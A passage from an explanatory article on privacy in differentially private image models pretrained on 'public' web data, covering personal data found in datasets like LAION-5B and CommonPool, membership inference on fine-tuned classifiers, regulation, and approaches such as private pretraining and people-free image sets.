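- A programmer reportedly uploaded the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet to GitHub by mistake. The coding assistant Copilot memorized the key, and another user emptied the wallet.

The risks are less direct with pictures. A person who puts a portrait on a professional homepage hasn't consented to a model using it to generate fake pornography. A model like CLIP, trained on enough of the web, could also make it easy to find every online picture of one person, including those posted under a pseudonym.

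According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, using information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which the information was shared, even if the information was never secret. Patients expect a doctor to discuss their illness with a specialist but not with their employer. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson, et al., 2025) applies another idea from legal scholars, practical obscurity, to scraping. Facts scattered over many little-read pages are hard to find, which protects the people they concern. Gathering the pages into one dataset removes that protection, even though anyone could already read each page.

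DP does not address whether a record should have been in the dataset, because its privacy limit is the same either way. Ponomareva and colleagues cite work on language models by Brown and others, who found that neither DP nor data cleaning fully matches what people expect when their writing becomes training data. One reason is that the line between public and private is blurred and depends on where someone revealed the information. In the interview with AIhub, Kamath accordingly proposed dropping the simple division of data into "public" and "private".

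### What the image collections contain

CIFAR-10, the best-known private benchmark in this field, is a separately labeled subset of TinyImages. Researchers at MIT and New York University built TinyImages from about 80 million pictures of 32×32 pixels taken from search engines. In mid-2020 they took it offline and asked everyone to delete their copies. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures had a racist slur as their label, and the collection included photographs taken up women's skirts without consent.

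Tramèr and colleagues count TinyImages among datasets retracted on privacy grounds, but its creators gave a somewhat different reason. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they cited derogatory categories and offensive images, which got in because a program had collected pictures for a list of nouns. They added that people can hardly recognize what is in such small pictures, so checking all 80 million by hand would not have solved the problem. The skirt photographs are still a plain violation of privacy, and nobody noticed them for over a decade. ImageNet, the most common public dataset in this research, also contains sensitive pictures, including some of children and some showing nudity.

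LAION-5B is far larger. It lists web links and captions for five billion images, taken from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, and users download the images from the original sites. Its English-language part, LAION-2B, is one of the public-data categories in the benchmark of Mokhtari and colleagues. In December 2023 the developers took LAION-5B down because a researcher had found links to child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024 they released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without the detected links. OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14, a public starting point in the benchmark, had already been trained on the original data, and deleting links doesn't change its weights.

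Hong and colleagues also describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's creators answered that this was up to the website hosting the pictures, because the dataset contains only links.

The most detailed evidence concerns CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs released by the DataComp project in April 2023. Its curators also started from Common Crawl, using snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data, and they ran a face detector so that the download program could blur faces. They intended the dataset for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times.

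In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the total. They used software to flag captions and text inside the pictures, then checked the flagged items by eye. They found credit cards, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

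For résumés they made an estimate, which shows how cautious the count was:

1. A keyword search returned 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 pictures were still available.
2. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't an obvious fake.
3. For 168 of them, the researchers found a public profile or news article that matched the document on at least three details, such as job title, city and year of graduation.

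Scaling up from the sample gives between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of identifiable people in the whole dataset. That is a small share, at least one picture in 94,000, but the number of people matters more because each document can list a home address, a disability or the birth dates of someone's children. The search missed documents in other languages and people without a public profile, so the true number is probably higher. The researchers estimate that the face detector also missed at least 100 million pictures with real faces, and users can turn off the face blurring.

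The audit also shows that data can stop being public. Every link in CommonPool worked in March 2023. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample failed, and in 19.0% of these failures the server refused permission. So about 4% of the sampled pictures were open when the curators collected them and closed two years later, but closing access doesn't change a model already trained on them.

One of the CLIP models that Mokhtari and colleagues tested was trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered subset of CommonPool. Filtering may have removed personal documents or increased their share, so the CommonPool audit's estimates don't apply directly to the subset.

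### Can anyone detect the pretraining images in a fine-tuned classifier?

A classifier doesn't necessarily leak the personal pictures in its pretraining data. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested for such leaks in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, using a form of membership inference in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given picture was in the pretraining set. The attacker can't see the pretrained network and can only send pictures to the fine-tuned classifier and read its confidence in each class.

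Standard attacks look at a classifier's confidence in a picture's true class, but a fine-tuned classifier may not have that class. Pretraining still affects its scores for other classes. When one picture of a dugong, a sea mammal, was in the pretraining set, classifiers fine-tuned on other categories were more confident that the picture showed an elephant or a platypus, but their score for "scissors" hardly changed.

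To exploit these traces, the attacker pretrains 128 shadow models, each on a random half of the pretraining data, so that about half of them are pretrained on any given picture. The attacker fine-tunes them all in the same way as the target, then collects each model's full list of scores for the picture and trains a small classifier to predict from that list whether the model was pretrained on the picture.

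The table gives the percentage of pretraining images that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% or 1% of other images. Guessing would identify 0.1% and 1%, respectively. Caltech 101 contains photographs of 101 kinds of object, and Oxford Pets contains photographs of cat and dog breeds.

| Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Layers fine-tuned | Privacy | At 0.1% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
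| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with broader classes | Last | None | 5.7 | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with broader classes | Last | ε = 1 | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with broader classes | Last | ε = 0.5 | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Last | None | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Last | ε = 1 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Last | ε = 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Oxford Pets | All | None | 0.5 | 2.6 |
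| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech 101 | Last | None | 20.7 | 41.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech 101 | Last three groups | None | 7.7 | 20.6 |

Private fine-tuning lowered the attack's success somewhat, probably because the noise made the classifiers less accurate. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.5 didn't lower it further. The noise went only into the new last layer, while the frozen network below it kept everything it had learned from the pretraining images. Changing more of the network's weights weakened the traces of those images but didn't erase them.

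Abascal and colleagues explain the differences between tasks with a simpler problem. Suppose that a statistician wants the average of a small dataset and improves the estimate by mixing in the average of a large, related one:

estimate = α · (average of the large set) + (1 − α) · (average of the small set).

The large set represents the pretraining data. In one example with 12,000 dimensions, the most accurate estimate used α = 0.77, and an attacker could tell members of the large set from non-members with an AUC of 96%. When the two sets were twice as far apart, the best α fell to 0.51 and the AUC to 78%. More useful pretraining data get more weight, and the result reveals more about them. The same pattern appears in the CIFAR-100 results, where the attack worked best on the most similar task and worst on pets.

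These figures don't show how much a classifier pretrained on billions of web images would leak. The attacker here knows the network's design, its training procedure and the kind of data in each stage, and the pretraining sets held only tens of thousands of images, which makes memorization easier. Jebreel and Sánchez also found that standard measures against overfitting greatly weaken attacks of this kind. *Inside the Black Box (2024)* considers pretrained language models and a weaker attacker, who doesn't know the network's design.

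The formal argument for public pretraining fails when private images also appear in the pretraining data. Abascal and colleagues put about 1,000 images in both the pretraining set and the private set, then fine-tuned the last layer with DP. Their attack identified 2.5% of these images at ε = 0.5 and 4.2% at ε = 1, with 0.1% false positives. This is more than 15 times the most it could have identified if DP had covered all of training (0.16% and 0.27%), because pretraining had already used the images without any privacy limit. The same would apply to a patient whose scan is in both a hospital's private set and a web crawl, and the medical records in LAION-5B show that such an overlap can happen.

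### Replies to the critique

Defenders of public pretraining can answer that the guarantee specifies exactly which images it covers. Tramèr and colleagues agree that the guarantee is rigorously defined, but they object to labeling the finished model "trained with differential privacy", because the phrase doesn't tell a reader which data the ε covers. The defense is a good one for patients in a hospital's private set, provided their images aren't also in the pretraining set, but it doesn't help people whose images are in the pretraining set.

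Another reply is that whoever put Peter W.'s number online did the harm, and the model only repeats it. Tramèr and colleagues answer by comparing this to doxing, in which someone posts a person's details in an easily accessible form. Collecting and spreading the details does harm even if they were already available in obscure places. They call this a subjective moral argument, and leave legal liability aside because it varies between countries. The cryptocurrency wallet case supports them, since Copilot gave the key to a stranger, even though the programmer made the original mistake.

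The answer is somewhat weaker when the model is a classifier. GPT-2 can output a phone number to someone who wasn't looking for it, whereas an attacker on a classifier must already have the picture and learns only whether it was in the pretraining set. If that set came from a web crawl, the attacker mostly learns that the picture was once online. Membership matters more when the pretraining set is sensitive. For example, membership in MIMIC-CXR, the X-ray collection that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used as public data in their experiments, reveals that a person was a hospital patient. A company that releases the model's weights also gives attackers more information than one that releases only its scores.

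If companies told people plainly which data a guarantee covers, they would correct a misleading label, but the model could still leak. Some people might still be misled, too. Tramèr and colleagues argue that DP is hard to understand even without public data, including for researchers, and that two classes of data with different protection make it harder. People also often don't know what is online about them, so they can't tell which class they are in.

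The worry about trust is harder to assess. Tramèr and colleagues fear that people who see a "private" model leak personal data will also distrust DP where organizations apply it to all the data they collect, as the US Census Bureau does. This prediction is plausible, but they don't measure any such loss of trust.

The last reply, correctly, is that non-private models have the same problem. A model fine-tuned with DP poses no greater risk to the people in its pretraining set than one fine-tuned without it, and in Abascal and colleagues' tests it usually leaked slightly less. Tramèr and colleagues accept that many of their criticisms apply to pretrained models in general. They think the problem is more serious under DP because a company that advertises privacy while treating the whole web as public weakens the meaning of "privacy". On this view, the problem specific to public pretraining under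 DP is how people describe the model, and a more careful description would fix it. Training on personal data without consent would still be a problem for every kind of model.

### Official guidance

Near and colleagues' guidelines for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) became final in March 2025. NIST says they should help organizations think consistently about vendors' promises, such as that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. In the draft, NIST (2023) warned that a guarantee becomes meaningless if its assumptions about whom to trust fail in practice. It also warned that pictures and text often don't show whose data they are, so defining what counts as one person's data can be difficult or impossible.

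Both warnings apply to public pretraining, though neither was written for it. Treating web images as harmless is an assumption about the real world, and the audit of CommonPool shows that it is partly false. A group photograph on a stranger's blog shows several people, and possibly none of them posted it.

European law is clearer about scraped data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable person, and Hong and colleagues point out that it has no general exemption for publicly accessible information. It has a narrow exception for sensitive data, such as health data, that people have manifestly made public themselves, but this wouldn't cover a photograph somebody else uploaded.

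The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied the GDPR to scraping in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) confirm that the law applies whenever scraping involves personal data. Companies often rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis, which requires them to have such an interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The guidelines suggest collecting only what is necessary, filtering out certain kinds of data, and skipping websites that clearly oppose scraping.

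The guidelines cover generative AI and private organizations, so they don't directly address a university that pretrains an image classifier. They are also not final, and the public could comment on them until October 30, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). The law itself may become looser. The privacy campaign group noyb wrote in *AI* (2026) that EU member states approved a change to the GDPR in October 2026 that creates "massive loopholes for AI".

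Some US state laws are closer to researchers' use of the word "public". California's privacy law exempts information that a company reasonably believes a person has lawfully made public, or that appeared in widely distributed media, and Oregon's has a similar exemption. California's exemption doesn't cover information that a person restricted to a particular audience, or biometric data that a company collected without the person's knowledge. The same scraped portrait can therefore be exempt in California and personal data in France, regardless of the ε that the model's developers report.

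### Sending data to someone else's server

Tramèr and colleagues raise a separate privacy problem that would remain even if every pretraining image were harmless. Public pretraining has worked best with very large networks. If a network is too large for a user's own device, the user has to send photographs to a server to be classified, and DP doesn't limit what the server's operator sees.

The best private ImageNet classifiers of 2022 had over 250 million weights and needed more than 100 billion arithmetic operations per image. A good home graphics card could run them, since the weights take up only about 1 gigabyte. Language models were much harder to run on consumer hardware. MobileBERT, a model designed for phones, has about 25 million weights, and the models that researchers were fine-tuning privately were 100 to 10,000 times as large.

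Suppose an application needs a certain accuracy to be worth using, and its developer can reach it in two ways. Fine-tuning a large pretrained network with DP protects the people in the private training set but requires users to upload their data. Fine-tuning a small network without DP lets users keep their data on their own devices but exposes the people in the training set.

Model size also affects privacy during training. In federated learning, devices train on their own data and share only updates to the model. A very large network doesn't fit on the devices, so the private data have to go to a central server before DP-SGD can protect them. Adjusting only a few weights reduces the work, but not enough for devices to train the largest models. Encryption methods that let a server compute on data it can't read were several orders of magnitude too slow for large models when Tramèr and colleagues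 wrote. Protected areas inside processors were faster but had limited security and couldn't hold networks with billions of weights.

Smaller models have since weakened this objection. Tramèr and colleagues note the growing interest in small but capable language models that run on a user's device. The objection was always weaker for image classifiers than for language models. The network that Berrada and colleagues fine-tuned on chest X-rays takes up about 300 megabytes, and the one that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fine-tuned takes up about 200. A hospital can run either on an ordinary computer and keep its patients' X-rays in the building. The objection still applies to a hospital that wants the features of a much larger network available only through another company's servers.

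## Can a model be pretrained without leaving personal data unprotected?

This is partly possible, but it usually lowers accuracy. A developer can pretrain with DP as well as fine-tune with it, which gives the pretraining images their own guarantee, or can pretrain on pictures that show no people. On 233 million web images, private pretraining lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 63.4%. On chest X-rays, it lowered the average AUC by about five points but still beat unprotected pretraining on everyday photographs when the fine-tuning was private. These guarantees cover single images, so they protect a person who appears in many images much less than the stated ε suggests.

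### Pretraining with DP on web images

Web collections contain résumés, medical pictures and other personal information, but researchers have usually treated them as public. *ViP* (Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) treats them as private and trains on them with DP-SGD. Because web images lack reliable labels, the training method has to learn from images alone. Contrastive learning doesn't suit DP-SGD because it compares each image with the others in the batch, so clipping each image's gradient no longer limits that image's influence. *ViP* instead uses a masked autoencoder, which hides 75% of each picture and learns to fill in the missing parts. Its error on each picture depends only on that picture, so clipping still limits the picture's influence.

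Learning without labels also takes many passes over the data, and every pass adds to ε. To shorten the private phase, the researchers first trained the network without privacy on 1.05 million computer-generated abstract textures, which serve the same purpose as Tang and colleagues' random patterns and contain no personal data. They then continued training privately, with a budget of ε = 8, on 233 million images from LAION-400M, an earlier collection of web links, many of which had stopped working.

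A linear probe trained on ImageNet without privacy, used to measure the quality of the features, reached 55.7% accuracy. This is about the same as AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet with labels (56.5%). Pretraining on the textures alone gave 49.8%. The private phase improved on this only with very large batches. It added 5.9 points with 98,304 images per batch, but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points with 8,192 images per batch and the same amount of computation.

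Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) improved on this in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* with DP-Cap, a network that learns to caption images. One part turns the image into features, and another predicts the caption from them piece by piece. A masked autoencoder has to reproduce backgrounds and other details that don't help classification, whereas a caption briefly summarizes what matters. Under DP, training can extract only a little information from each example, so a better summary should help. Each example's loss also depends only on its own image and caption, unlike CLIP's loss, which compares captions across the batch.

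DP-Cap could be trained with even larger batches, of 1.3 million pairs, which made the noise in each average gradient almost ten times smaller than ViP's. Like ViP, it was first trained on synthetic textures. It was then trained privately, at ε = 8, on 233 million image-caption pairs from LAION-2B. The researchers had removed near-duplicates and pornographic images from these data and had blurred faces. The table gives linear-probe accuracy, in percent, for networks of similar size. iNaturalist contains photographs of plant and animal species.

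| Pretraining | Privacy | ImageNet | Places-365 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic textures only | No real images | 49.8 | 43.2 | 32.4 |
| ViP | ε = 8 | 55.7 | 46.1 | 38.1 |
| DP-Cap | ε = 8 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 44.5 |
| Masked autoencoder, same images as DP-Cap | None | 62.5 | 51.0 | 42.3 |
| Captioner, same images as DP-Cap | None | 77.5 | 56.3 | 63.9 |

DP-Cap did slightly better than a masked autoencoder trained on the same images without privacy. The fairer comparison is with the same captioner trained without privacy, which was 14.1 points better on ImageNet and 19.4 points better on iNaturalist. A larger version of DP-Cap, with about 407 million weights, reached 65.8% on ImageNet, which narrowed the gap a little. Zero-shot accuracy fell much more. DP-Cap classified 7.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 25.2% for the non-private captioner and 62.2% for CLIP, so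 it can't replace CLIP where no labelled images are available.

The approach also needs a very large dataset. Sander and colleagues trained probes on only ten labelled ImageNet pictures per class, a harder test that shows differences between features more clearly. At ε = 8, accuracy was 31.8% after pretraining on all 233 million pairs, 13.3% with a tenth of them and 8.1% with a hundredth. Training the largest network took 13 days on 128 graphics processors, down from an estimated 61 days before improvements to the code.

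These probes all used ImageNet without protection. An organization with private images needs a second private phase, and Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning ViP on ImageNet at ε = 8. It reached 50.3%, compared with 39.2% for the best result from training from scratch. But the network pretrained only on synthetic textures reached 48.9%, so 233 million protected web images added only 1.4 points. Unprotected web images add far more. Berrada and colleagues reached 88.5% at the same ε, though with a network about 11 times as large, and De and colleagues' 50-layer network, pretrained on JFT, reached 75.4%. At these network and dataset sizes, DP removes most of the benefit of web pretraining for a private ImageNet task.

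### Beginning with a small public set

Private pretraining is hardest at the start. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, analysed why, by estimating how much one step of DP-SGD lowers the loss. With the best learning rate, the progress per training image is about

½ |G|⁴ / [B·GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ²tr(H)/(Bc²)].

Here G is the true average gradient, H is the curvature matrix of the loss, Σ measures how much gradients differ between images, B is the batch size and c is the average factor by which clipping rescales a gradient. Ordinary training has the same formula without the last term, which Bu and colleagues call the "decelerator". This term grows with the noise σ and the total curvature tr(H).

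A larger batch shrinks the decelerator but increases the first term, so an intermediate batch size is best. At that size, private training makes as much progress per image as ordinary training with twice the batch. Doubling the batch loses little progress per image when the images' gradients differ a lot, because tr(HΣ) then dominates the formula. Bu and colleagues measured the terms during training and found that tr(HΣ) dominates during fine-tuning but not early in pretraining. A short phase of training on public data can therefore take the network past the stage at which noise slows training most.

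"Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data" treats the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1K as public and pretrains a network on them without labels, using a method called DINO. Training switches to DP-SGD when performance on public validation images stops improving, so timing the switch uses none of the privacy budget. The private data are about 11 million labelled images from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, so roughly 10% of all the training images have no privacy protection. On the private task, which has about 11,000 classes, the network reaches 41.5% accuracy at ε = 8 and 39.8% at ε = 2, compared with about 47% for the best non-private networks.

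Much of the network's usefulness on other tasks came from the public phase. Bu and colleagues report leads over ViP of 9.6 points on Places-365 and 21.9 on iNaturalist, but they fine-tuned their whole network and compared it with linear probes on ViP. When both use linear probes, the leads are 6.9 points on Places-365 and 11.0 on iNaturalist. The public phase contributed 6.0 and 5.4 of those points, and the private phase added the other 0.9 and 5.6.

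The private phase helped most when labels were scarce. After non-private fine-tuning on ten CIFAR-100 images per class, accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 47.3% for the public phase alone. The private phase helped much less when fine-tuning was also private. With ε = 8 for both private pretraining and fine-tuning, it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 85.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 77.2% to 78.4% on Food-101, a set of food photographs. With pretraining at the stricter ε = 2, both accuracies fell below those of the public phase alone. A network of the same design trained on the same two collections without any privacy reached 90.9% and 84.5%, though its training also processed twice as many images.

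Bu and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on the pretraining images. It was correct 51.3% of the time at ε = 8 and 53.8% without noise, while random guessing gives 50%. Because the attack barely worked even without noise, this test can't show how much protection the noise adds.

The public tenth of the data here was ImageNet-1K, which closely matches the private images and contains pictures of people who never agreed to this use.

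### Pretraining with DP on patients' X-rays

For medical images, the most useful pretraining data are other patients' records, which are also the hardest to call public. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues pretrained one network with DP-SGD on the 153,255 MIMIC-CXR X-rays (ε = 7.93, δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶). They then fine-tuned it on the five other collections, as they did with the networks pretrained without DP-SGD. The table gives average AUC in percent.

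| Test | MIMIC-CXR, no privacy | MIMIC-CXR with DP | DINOv3 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned at ε ≤ 1 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Tested on a collection left out of training, ε ≤ 1 | 76.5 | 70.6 | 67.3 | 62.9 |
| Worst-served group of patients, ε ≤ 1 | 78.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 61.3 |

At ε ≤ 1, the privately pretrained network came second on every collection, behind the network pretrained on X-rays without privacy protection. Across all four privacy budgets, it beat DINOv3 in 18 of 20 comparisons and ImageNet pretraining in all 20. It had no advantage over either when the fine-tuning was not private, so a hospital gains from private X-ray pretraining only if it also fine-tunes privately to protect its own patients.

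The private network was pretrained on about 1,500 times fewer images than DP-Cap. So few were enough because they were labeled for the same five findings as the later task. Like the other X-ray network, it had tuning advantages over the ImageNet network, which may explain part of its lead over that network. The five-point loss from private pretraining is the more reliable figure because the two X-ray networks differ only in whether their pretraining was private.

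In the same study, networks trained from random weights stayed below 57% at every privacy budget, even on datasets almost as large as MIMIC-CXR. The private pretraining must therefore have used better settings or started from weights that already contained useful features. If those weights came from ImageNet, the privacy guarantee does not cover the people in ImageNet.

The two groups of patients also get different protection. The ε ≤ 1 guarantee applies to patients in the fine-tuning set. For those in MIMIC-CXR, one X-ray can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 2,800, compared with 2.7 at ε = 1. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that developers of open medical models release networks pretrained with DP and state the guarantee, so that hospitals can fine-tune them privately. This would clearly improve on releasing weights trained without DP, although the formal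 guarantee at ε ≈ 8 is weak.

### Pictures that show nobody

Another option is to leave personal images out, which needs no noise. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, built a set of about 1.4 million photographs without people:

1. They began with 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and kept the 17 million whose licence allows anyone to reuse them with credit.
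2. After discarding damaged files, they ran face and person detectors and removed every picture with a detection, which left 6 million.
3. They allowed at most 80 pictures per photographer and sampled about 1.4 million.
4. Paid annotators checked these for people, body parts, names, licence plates, signatures and offensive content, and flagged about 2%.

Networks pretrained on PASS without labels did about as well on new tasks as networks pretrained on ImageNet. PASS gave the best results in eight of 13 tests with frozen features. In object detection and segmentation, the two differed by at most about one point after fine-tuning, and PASS matched ImageNet even at estimating human poses. Removing the pictures of people from ImageNet also had almost no effect. Pictures of people seem to contribute little to general-purpose features.

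Asano and colleagues tested all of this without DP. Private fine-tuning should benefit similarly, since it needs good features, no matter how the network learned them. Pretraining on 1.3 million unlabeled ImageNet images in Bu and colleagues' public phase led to 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. A dataset of the same size and similar quality but without people should come close to that. It would probably help less on X-rays, as ImageNet does, and it's too small to replace collections such as JFT and LAION-2B, which hold hundreds of millions or billions of images.

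A photograph can reveal private information even if no face is visible. *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a 2025 guide to private synthetic data, gives the example of a photograph of someone's kitchen, which reveals private information about the home. The photograph's licence doesn't remove the privacy concern, because it records the photographer's permission, not the resident's.

Pretraining on data from people who agreed to this use would avoid the problem, but the X-ray collections above do not meet that condition. Review boards waived individual consent for MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, VinDr-CXR and UKA-CXR. The US National Institutes of Health removed identifying information from ChestX-ray14 before releasing it, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found no report of a consent procedure.

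### Protecting a person instead of an image

All the private pretraining described here protects one image, or one image and its caption, at a time. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes this as suitable when each person contributes at most one image. The X-ray collections don't meet that condition, since ChestX-ray14 and UKA-CXR average 3.6 X-rays per patient, CheXpert 2.7 and PadChest 1.6. Some patients have many more, and a patient's guarantee weakens with each additional X-ray.

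Protecting patients is feasible here because the records in these four collections link each X-ray to a patient. One way is to cap the number of X-rays per patient and train at a stricter ε. With a cap of three, giving each patient ε = 3 requires ε = 1 per X-ray, leaving δ aside. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' results suggest that the stricter ε might reduce AUC only slightly. On CheXpert, moving from ε ≤ 3 to ε ≤ 1 lowered AUC from 78.3% to 78.0% after unprotected X-ray pretraining and from 68.5% to 67.2% after ImageNet pretraining. Another way is to combine all of a patient's gradients into one and clip the result, so that the guarantee covers the patient directly.

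Web images are much harder, because nobody knows who is in them. If a "person" means whoever uploaded the picture, an account name may be enough to group the images. If it means anyone who appears in the picture, grouping them could require face recognition on hundreds of millions of strangers, which would itself invade their privacy. DP-Cap removes near-duplicates, which keeps one photograph from counting many times but doesn't help with different photographs of the same person. Blurring faces helps only partly because, as Asano and colleagues point out, the surroundings can still identify someone and a reverse image search can find the original picture.

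Even with perfect records, person-level protection would substantially reduce accuracy at this scale. Suppose nobody appeared in more than eight of DP-Cap's 233 million pairs. Giving each person ε = 8 would then require ε = 1 per pair, again leaving δ aside. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, lowering ε from 8 to 1 per pair reduced accuracy with ten labelled images per class from 31.8% to 19.9%.

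A group photograph raises a further problem because it contains several people's data. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna et al., 2025) defines a privacy guarantee for such data. Each training example comes with a list of the people it concerns, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in any or all of the examples that list one particular person, including those that also list others. Before training, an algorithm selects a subset in which each person appears at most k times. DP-SGD then trains on this subset with enough noise to mask the influence of k examples.

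Choosing the largest such subset is simple when every example has one owner, but computationally intractable in general when examples have several. A wedding picture with 40 guests counts towards the limit for each of them, so a method that tries to keep many pictures favours those with few people. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues found that a simple greedy selection was usually about as good as more elaborate ones. Their guarantee protects the contents of the examples but treats the lists of people as fixed, so it doesn't formally hide who appears with whom. They tested the method on a synthetic task and on training a transformer, and they note that it may be hard to apply to photographs if someone must first identify the faces. For such data, they suggest assuming a limit on each person's images or assigning each image to one person. The second option leaves everyone else in the picture without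 a guarantee of their own.
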